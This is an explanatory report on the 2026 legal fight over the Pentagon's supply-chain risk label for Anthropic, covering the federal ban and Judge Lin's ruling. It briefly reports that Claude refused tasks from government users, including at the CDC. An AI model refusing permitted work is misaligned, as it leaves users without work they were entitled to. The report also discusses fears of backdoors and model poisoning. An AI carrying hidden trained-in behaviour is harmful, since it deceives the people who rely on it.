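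The Pentagon already had rules on autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, allows them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them. Some defenses against sudden or massed attacks can skip that review if people supervise them. That exemption would probably cover the sleeping base Michael described. The Pentagon also told the *Washington Post*, whose report the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried, that a human takes part in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Given these existing policies, an official could fairly ask what Anthropic's limit added.

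It added a promise that the Pentagon could not change alone. The department can rewrite its own directive. Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and it called for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. He named testing and certification among the obstacles. He told Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up the board. So Michael was asking Anthropic to rely on safeguards that his own board might be able to waive. He may not have intended to change the rules on weapons, but a supplier had some reason to want the point in writing.

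Parnell said on 26 February that the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but a week later Michael said he wanted them for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, part of which would be in space. He said nobody could station a person in orbit to aim at a hypersonic missile in 90 seconds, and AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy. He also wanted more autonomy for armed drones and underwater vehicles, to keep up with China. The Pentagon's claim that the limits were red herrings is therefore less convincing for weapons than for surveillance.

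Golden Dome also creates a difficulty for Anthropic. Michael says the company accepted his point about it, and its drafts allowed missile defense. But a model too unreliable to choose targets on the ground is no more accurate in space. Anthropic could answer that errors do less harm there, because shooting at a decoy wastes an interceptor while shooting at the wrong vehicle kills people. That is sensible, but it makes the limit depend on weighing one danger against another, which the Pentagon considers its own job.

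### Whether the limits were a veto

Hegseth objected that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Anthropic had no literal veto, because it could neither see what the military did with Claude nor switch it off. Michael's deeper fear was that a refusal built into the model might appear for the first time in combat. That is a real risk with any language model, and the Pentagon's tests before deployment may not catch every case. The "any lawful use" clause would not remove this risk, because a contract can let the military ask Claude for anything, but only training and testing can make Claude likely to comply.

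Albergotti compared Anthropic with the maker of a fighter jet. The maker may warn the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it doesn't ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. This is a good argument against a limit based only on the risk of malfunction. Militaries are used to judging whether a risky machine is worth using, and they know more than Anthropic does about the alternatives. The argument is weaker when applied to civilians, who would bear some of the risk and have no say in the purchase.

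Amodei also wrote that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", because they cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Better engineering would not fully meet this objection. He did not say what guardrails would be enough or who would decide. A limit with no stated end looks more like a policy on how to fight wars than a warning about a product, and Hegseth had grounds to resent it.

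He could also buy from someone else, but this was harder than it is for most products. The Pentagon had let Anthropic become its only supplier on classified systems, and an official admitted to Axios that competitors were "just behind" in specialized government work. This gave Anthropic far more leverage than a supplier normally has, and it is the best reason to take the word "veto" seriously. That leverage was already shrinking, because xAI had agreed to bring its model, Grok, into classified systems and the Pentagon was in talks with Google and OpenAI.

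### The last day

A source told Axios that Michael was still on the phone offering Anthropic a deal on Friday when Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, such as location records, web browsing and financial information bought from brokers. If the source is right, surveillance was still blocking an agreement when the talks ended, although Michael said the following week that mass surveillance was not the Pentagon's business.

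Trump posted his order to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Anthropic's deadline.

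## The federal ban and the supply-chain risk label

The government took four measures against Anthropic, which news reports often treated as a single ban. Trump and Hegseth each posted an order on social media on 27 February 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth made two formal determinations that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. One was under Section 3252, which Congress passed for the Pentagon in 2010. The other was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which the heads of other agencies can also use.

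| Measure | Date | Core of the wording | Whom it bound | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Agencies must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" | Every federal agency | None |
| Hegseth directive | 27 February, 5:14 p.m. | Military contractors may not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" | The Pentagon and every company that does business with the military | None |
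| Section 3252 determination | 3 March | Using Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's "covered systems" presents a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon and its suppliers, for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
| FASCSA determination | 3 March | Using them in the Pentagon's "covered procurements" presents a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon and its suppliers, for information technology | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |

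### The two posts

Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he allowed a six-month phase-out for those "like the Department of War" that already relied on Claude. He wrote that the government neither needed nor wanted the technology, and he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Agencies had little guidance beyond Trump's post. By April the government had issued no government-wide instructions for carrying out the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

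Hegseth's post, which Anthropic attached to its *Petition for Review* (2026), went up about 15 minutes after the company's deadline. He directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, "effective immediately", barred military contractors from dealing with it. He said the decision was final and required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, until the Pentagon could move to "a better and more patriotic service".

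The ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic was broad. A company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either its Army sales or Claude. Read literally, the ban would also have stopped Google, which supplies AI for GenAI.mil, from doing business with Anthropic, even though Google owns at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock.

Congress imposed a similar restriction in a law for the 2019 budget year, which bars federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, an early analysis by the law firm Venable, pointed out that Congress had explicitly authorized this "Huawei ban" and that Hegseth's ban had no comparable support. On the evening of the post, Anthropic similarly objected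 that a label under Section 3252 could affect Claude's use only in Pentagon contracts.

The government's lawyers eventually agreed that no statute supported the contractor ban. They asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. But at a hearing in March they had refused to agree to an injunction against that part of the post, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it when the court ruled in late August. The court observed that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

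### What the formal notices covered

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, both dated the day before. Hegseth used Section 3252 to exclude the company from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. These are systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding troops and operating weapons.

FASCSA gave Hegseth broader authority than Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that an agency head can use FASCSA to bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Hegseth applied FASCSA to all of Anthropic's covered products and authorized every kind of exclusion the law allows. The order was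 to remain in effect until he changed or ended it in writing.

FASCSA normally requires an agency head to warn a supplier and let it respond before acting. The agency head can postpone this step if an urgent national security interest requires it, and Hegseth declared in a single sentence that one did. Anthropic says it did not see that sentence, or any of the reasons for the label, until 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

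Neither determination stopped contractors from using Claude in their other work. Amodei said the notice applied only when customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers reached much the same conclusion.

Later in March, the Justice Department interpreted the Section 3252 label even more narrowly. According to Wiley, the department said the label applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Under that reading, a contractor could even use Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The department said the Pentagon could forbid this but would have to do so separately.

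So the boot company could keep using Claude, but its managers might not have known that in early March. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, an alert from the law firm Taft around that time, said the label forced companies seeking Pentagon business to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. This accurately summarized Hegseth's post but not the formal notices. A contractor unsure which to believe had good reason to obey the broader version if it earned more from the Pentagon than it saved by using Claude.

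### Michael's case for the label

The government explained the label in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced his decision. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, assessed in it whether the Pentagon could trust the company. On 3 March the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer recommended the label and attached his memorandum. Hegseth made both determinations the same day.

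Michael wrote that Anthropic, by insisting on contract terms stricter than the law, "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He thought this was enough to meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He said the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are secret ways into a system. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

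Michael's other arguments concerned Anthropic's behavior. He said the company had asked for a role in approving operations, apparently referring to the disputed "call us" remark. He also said it had used the talks for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. In his view, each of these raised the risk, until a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

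The technical claims do not hold up well in this form, since an installed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot reach it.

The Pentagon's tests might miss a reluctance in a new model, and this more modest worry is harder to dismiss. But the government conceded that the risk was no greater with Claude than with any other company's "black box" model. The argument for singling out Anthropic therefore depends on whether the company was less trustworthy than its competitors.

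Michael had a point, though not a conclusive one. A supplier that believes some lawful missions are wrong has a motive to interfere with them, and the Pentagon should not have to wait for sabotage before protecting itself. The D.C. Circuit later accepted that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fears, partly because Claude had refused tasks from government users.

But most of what Michael cited as evidence of Anthropic's hostility was open disagreement. A company planning to secretly sabotage the military would more likely have accepted the "any lawful use" clause and kept quiet.

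Michael also did not explain why the Pentagon needed such a strong measure. Both laws require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Hegseth made that finding, but nothing in the record before the San Francisco court describes what alternatives he considered. Anthropic suggested several, such as ending its contract, declining to sign new ones, or limiting the label to projects that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

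The government's best answer came later, when its lawyers argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products the Pentagon bought from other companies. This was a real problem, because much of the military's access to Claude came through partners such as Palantir, and a label that reaches subcontractors solves it. However, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted, Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and ordinary procurement rules can also keep an excluded company out of subcontracts.

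### "Very close"

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determinations, Michael emailed Amodei again. He wrote that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received Hegseth's letters later that day.

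The court had difficulty reconciling this email with a memorandum, written two days earlier, in which Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable risk. Perhaps he still wanted a deal and thought one would persuade Hegseth to withdraw the label, which Hegseth could do at any time. The government's lawyers later offered the continuing talks as evidence that the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. But the talks weaken the security argument, because a new contract would not have stopped a saboteur, though it could have settled a disagreement about terms.

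An internal memo by Amodei made things worse that week. He wrote it on 27 February, and it appeared in the press in an article that the government's index dates to 4 March. OpenAI had announced a deal to replace Claude in classified systems within hours of Hegseth's post. In the memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He also suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologized for the memo on 5 March.

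The government has since cited the article in court as further evidence against Anthropic. The article cannot have been the reason for the label, because Hegseth had already made his determination when it appeared, and nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen Amodei's memo by then. The article may have made a last-minute agreement harder to reach. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the label was in force, and O'Brien and Toropin reported that this appeared to end any chance of further negotiation.

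### Removing Claude from the military

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The San Francisco court dates her memorandum 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it 6 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also dates it 6 March.

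Davies wanted officials to start with critical systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the deadline. These requirements went further than the Justice Department's reading of the Section 3252 label, which still let contractors use Claude as a tool.

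Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for "mission-critical activities" with no workable alternative, and only if the requesting unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. An expert quoted by The Star expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because contractors might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Claude was hard to give up partly because the United States was at war with Iran. A source told CBS that Claude was mainly used to summarize large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day. He said AI was doing work that used to take days, although a person remained involved.

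Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if an adversary exploited the Pentagon's weaknesses, yet her order left Claude in place for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the Pentagon could not really have believed there was an emergency. The delay also makes it hard to see why the company could not have had a week or two to respond. But the delay alone does not prove that officials were insincere. Armies sometimes have to keep using equipment they distrust until they can replace it, and removing Claude overnight during a war might have been more dangerous than keeping it.

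Davies also moved the deadline, issuing a second memorandum on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and set a new date of 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memoranda almost identical, except that Davies had removed the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The timing suggests he was responding to the San Francisco court's temporary order against the Section 3252 label, which took effect on 2 April but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

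Even so, the order took months to pass down through the Air Force to its contractors. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. A contractor may not know that it uses Claude, since software companies often build on one another's products. Breaking Defense warned that taking an accurate inventory could be complicated.

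### How civilian agencies complied

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that Friday. It had announced its own deal for Claude Gov only the previous August. The agency said it stood with the president against "attempts to politicize" national security work. It also removed Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers.

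State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor, "[p]er POTUS". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to use Claude. On Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping Anthropic's products "[a]t the direction of @POTUS", and by the end of the week its staff could no longer use Claude. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

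In their messages, officials at State and the Treasury cited the president's order as their reason, not a problem with Claude. That is unsurprising after a direct order, but it means the speed and number of these decisions are weak evidence about whether Claude was a security risk. Hegseth's formal determinations did not apply to these agencies.

Some of the agencies that Anthropic sued took only interim measures or no relevant action. On 3 April, after the San Francisco court had blocked Trump's order, the General Services Administration restored Claude to its platform and Anthropic to the supplier list.

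### First reactions

CBS reported that this was said to be the first time the government had designated an American company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said only that the government had never before "publicly" applied the label to an American company, a sensible qualification because Section 3252 sometimes lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses. The usual targets had been foreign. In its 2012 instructions for using the law, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

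Hegseth notified the leaders of both houses of Congress and several committees, including the armed services and intelligence committees, of the decision. According to *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026), Hegseth based it partly on the Pentagon's risk analysis and on senior officials' view that Anthropic's usage restrictions endangered national security. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on both the armed services and intelligence committees, called the decision "a dangerous misuse of a tool meant to address adversary-controlled technology". Other senators accused the government of an "incoherent and extreme position" because it had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude.

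Some on the right objected too. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, saw "massive overreach" that would hurt both American AI companies and the military's access to good technology. Former CIA director Michael Hayden, retired military leaders and other former officials wrote to lawmakers that the label exists to protect the country from companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", and that using it on an American company for keeping its safeguards was "a category error".

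Contractors were more cautious in public. Lockheed Martin said it would follow Trump's and the Pentagon's direction and look for other language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Microsoft decided it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Several trade associations complained to the San Francisco court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They also worried that the government might do the same to their members without any findings or process.

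Most of the early support for the label came from inside the administration. The Pentagon repeated its demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses and said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, echoed Trump's attack on Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA label in April, Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

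Fifteen outside groups, including former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case over the supply-chain risk label. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, and the court ruled in the Pentagon's favor.

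## The California ruling that the penalties were retaliation

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March 2026, five days after receiving Hegseth's letters. It filed two cases because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under one of them, FASCSA, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Parloff explained in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The other case, which challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 label, went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee on the federal district court in San Francisco. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and 17 other federal bodies, including the Treasury and the National Endowment for the Arts.

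### The March injunction

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 label. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100. Such a bond compensates the other side if the injunction turns out to be a mistake, so Lin presumably did not expect the injunction to cost the government much.

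The Pentagon could still switch from Claude to another supplier, which Lin thought undercut the case for the penalties. If officials were worried about the chain of command, she wrote, they "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). She also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the law lets officials brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with them (The Daily Beast, *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*). Michael wrote on X that night that the decision was "a disgrace" with dozens of factual errors.

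At that stage Anthropic had to show only that it would probably win. In June both sides asked for summary judgment, a final decision that a judge can make without a trial when neither side disputes the facts that matter. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges and the libertarian Cato Institute, which joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026).

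### The July hearing

Lin opened the hearing on 30 July by telling the lawyers that the government's record looked much as it had in March, and if anything worse. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, then gave the fullest version of the security argument. According to Parloff, he compared Claude with a rifle. The Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specifications, Harlow argued, but it cannot do this with a frontier AI model, and the developer knows far more than the customer about what is inside. The Pentagon also wants the newest models, so it has to ask with each one whether the developer has slipped in a new guardrail, and it therefore needs developers it can trust.

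Lin asked whether drones were really different, since any shipment might contain a hidden component that makes them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than even ordinary software. He agreed that the government needed specific facts to explain why it had lost trust in Anthropic, and cited the company's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause, its executive's question about a military operation, the refusals at the CDC, its publicity about the talks and Amodei's hostile memo to his staff. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every frontier model is opaque, so opacity could not explain why the government had singled out Anthropic.

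Lin also asked Harlow whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended every defense contract held by anyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that it could no longer trust them. Harlow would not say outright that it would, saying the answer depended on what facts the government could offer. Lin later wrote in her ruling that a similar reluctance was a sign of the "slippery slope ahead".

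### The test for retaliation

Lin issued her 59-page decision on 27 August. The First Amendment protects speech from government punishment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government argued that the dispute was about contract terms and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the Court treated a union's bargaining with a government employer as speech on matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships. Lin held that Anthropic's explanations of its two limits and the reasons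 for them were protected speech, whether made in public or directly to the Pentagon.

The government did not contest that its actions would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they feared being associated with it. In addition, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the penalties would inhibit professional debate about AI's risks.

Establishing motive took more argument. Lin pointed to the timing and to the officials' words. The penalties came the day after Amodei published his refusal. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and attacked its rhetoric, and he and Trump had said the company tried to "strong-arm" the military. Lin thought this phrase referred to public pressure, because the private emails were polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

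That reading of "strong-arm" is open to doubt. Both men also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, and an official could easily describe a supplier's refusal to change its terms as strong-arming, even if the emails were polite. Michael's memorandum is much better evidence for Lin's conclusion, because in it he complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and counted this as part of the risk.

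### Whether the government would have done the same anyway

Once Anthropic had met the test, the government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalties without a desire to retaliate. Showing that it could have imposed them lawfully was not enough. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking out. They also noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the penalties came only when it refused to drop its limits.

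Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this. Both limits had been in Anthropic's terms throughout two years of good relations, and officials had given the company high security clearances. She found no sign that anyone had called Anthropic untrustworthy or a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers offered one of Michael's emails as evidence that trust was breaking down, but in it he asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

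The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have prevented the label. That reading probably goes too far, since Hegseth had presented the clause as a way for Anthropic to avoid the label. But the government's position still has a problem. If signing would have prevented the label, the label was a poor response to secret tampering, which no contract can rule out. If signing would not have prevented it, Anthropic's refusal to sign cannot have been the reason for it.

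The government's best evidence is the ultimatum. Hegseth threatened the label on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term, not that it stop talking. This suggests that he might have punished a private refusal too. Lin answered that the threat came only after weeks of press coverage. The coverage did come first, but the threat also came at the end of a failing negotiation, when a frustrated customer might have made it anyway.

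The government, not Anthropic, had the burden of proving that Hegseth would not have tolerated a quiet refusal. It had no document from before the ultimatum in which anyone assessed Anthropic as a risk. Lin thought the record showed Michael trying to make a deal while Hegseth and Trump separately made a public example of the company. She found it plausible that the government would have quietly signed a contract with Anthropic after it finished punishing the company.

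### Government as customer

The government also asked Lin to apply a more lenient test. Under *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, the government can restrict its own employees' speech more than the public's because it needs to run its offices efficiently. Courts weigh the employee's right to speak against that need. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors.

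Lin held that the approach did not fit this case. Any customer might end a contract, but Trump had barred Anthropic from the whole government, and Hegseth had forbidden other companies to deal with it in their private business. Harlow had conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside a contractual relationship.

She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too. She said the penalties went far beyond guarding against a tampered model, since they applied to agencies with no role in national security. She also counted the government's own behavior against it, citing Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email and the White House's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos.

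An appeals court might look more closely at *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a Ninth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026. The judges rejected a union's retaliation claim against an executive order, even though talking points released with the order contained hostile remarks, because they found that Trump would have issued it anyway for legitimate security reasons. Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in Trump's and Hegseth's orders themselves. That difference is real, but the Section 3252 determination is more like the order in the union case than the two posts are, because it is a formal document that gives a security reason.

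### The retreat from the backdoor theory

In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. But in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of a model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that Anthropic's access to a model already in use was "not DoW's true concern".

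Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector had told the US District Court for the Northern District of California in sworn statements that the company cannot access or change a model once it is installed. The government did not dispute those statements. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

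The remaining theory was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might train a harmful behavior into a future model before handing it over. This is technically possible, and a buyer would have trouble detecting it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before installing it and decides when to install a new one, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Her answer settles the legal question, because the government needed evidence. But the tests might still miss a well-hidden flaw. Harlow's comparison with the rifle is still persuasive on that point, though it applies to every developer's models.

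Lin treated the change of argument as evidence itself. When officials replace one reason with another during a lawsuit, a judge may suspect that neither was the real one. The change may have been innocent, if Michael learned from Anthropic's evidence that he had misunderstood the technology. But in that case, Hegseth imposed the label based on a mistake.

### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually includes notice and a chance to object. Damage to a person's reputation triggers this right only if it comes with the loss of some legal benefit, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". For example, a Wisconsin law let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them liquor. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that the people named were entitled to a hearing.

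Lin found the same combination here, since the government had officially labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that Hesai should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the Pentagon listed the company.

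Anthropic had no such chance. Hegseth's letter gave it 30 days to appeal after the label had taken effect, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only through the lawsuit. Lin thought an earlier exchange would have been useful because the Pentagon's main fear rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could have cleared up.

In an emergency, the government can act before explaining why, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. Lin saw no comparable urgency here, because the Pentagon had tested the models it was already using and could decide when to install new ones. The government also pointed out that Section 3252 lets it keep some information secret, but it had filed its whole record on the court's public docket, so secrecy cannot have kept it from explaining itself first.

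The Pentagon could have met the requirement in this part of the ruling fairly easily, by sending Anthropic a letter with its reasons and reading the reply before deciding. Lin also accepted that many labels under Section 3252 would need no advance notice, because the target would be a foreign company without due-process rights or there would be a genuine emergency.

### "Adversary" and "sabotage"

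Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage" a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The adversary's purpose must be to spy on the system, disrupt it or otherwise impair it.

Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictive contract terms met this definition. Lin held that they did not, because the definition describes covert acts and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She cited a 2010 Senate report that described the problem as counterfeit parts and malicious code. The government's lawyers tried to link the contract terms to sabotage by arguing that a company frustrated in negotiations might resort to it, but Lin saw no basis for that inference. She wrote that such a reading would let the defense secretary label any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, and would make the limits Congress had put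 on his power meaningless.

Her ruling left open the possibility that an American company could be an adversary. A domestic supplier that planted malicious code would presumably qualify, but the Pentagon would need a specific reason to suspect that a supplier might do so.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to tell certain congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's six identical notices discussed none. A Pentagon regulation requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risk assessments, but the government did not show that anyone had amended the regulation.

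The government called these errors harmless. Hegseth had made up his mind, and a better letter to Congress would probably not have changed it. But following the rule about who writes the assessment could have made a difference, because an intelligence official with no part in the contract talks might have asked whether Anthropic could actually do what Michael feared.

Finally, Lin held that the Pentagon's explanation for the label was probably a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the label. The only earlier supporting document was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after the ultimatum, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks. An official may start out with a preference, but Lin did not think a few days of paperwork was comparable to the six weeks of reconsideration behind an agency decision that the Supreme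 Court upheld in 2022.

### What Anthropic won and lost

Anthropic won most of its claims. Lin put the ruling into effect with a separate order, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She declared all three measures unlawful, permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and canceled the label and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She also canceled steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. Trump was not a defendant, so her order binds the agencies but not him.

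The government had asked Lin to send the label back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. Harlow had predicted that the Pentagon would fix any defects and reach the same decision. Lin did send it back, but she canceled it first because she thought its faults were too serious to fix with better paperwork. She also refused to delay her order by seven days, writing that the government had been under the March injunction for five months and had not shown that it caused any harm.

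Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by giving an order that neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized. Lin wrote that the company had mentioned the relevant contracting laws only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She therefore did not decide what limits apply when a president tells agencies to avoid a supplier for reasons other than retaliation.

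Lin ruled for the Federal Reserve, the Social Security Administration, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President on every claim because they had done nothing to carry out the measures. Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA lost on free speech and due process but won on a narrower claim about unauthorized agency sanctions, because the record did not show that their steps were final.

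The Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier through lawful means, as MeriTalk noted. Harlow had told Lin in July that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Claude and expected to finish by 30 September. Lin's ruling did not require it to stop the wind-down. The ruling also left the FASCSA label in place because Lin had no power to review it.

### How well the ruling answers its critics

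The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in the Washington case, objects to the military relying on a vendor that keeps control over its product. Lin's ruling partly answers this, since Anthropic had no technical control over an installed model and the Pentagon could end Anthropic's contractual control by ending the contract. The objection is a sound reason to change suppliers, which Lin never disputed, but a much weaker reason to bar Anthropic from selling to the Treasury or to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude in its private business.

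Her answer is less complete on how the Pentagon could keep Claude out of products it buys from other companies. She cited a rule that stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has suspended or debarred. But that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which may include the ordinary version of Claude. It also applies only once the government has begun formal exclusion proceedings. The Pentagon could instead write a restriction into its own contracts. That might be slower and leave more gaps than a label, but it would be easier to limit to military work.

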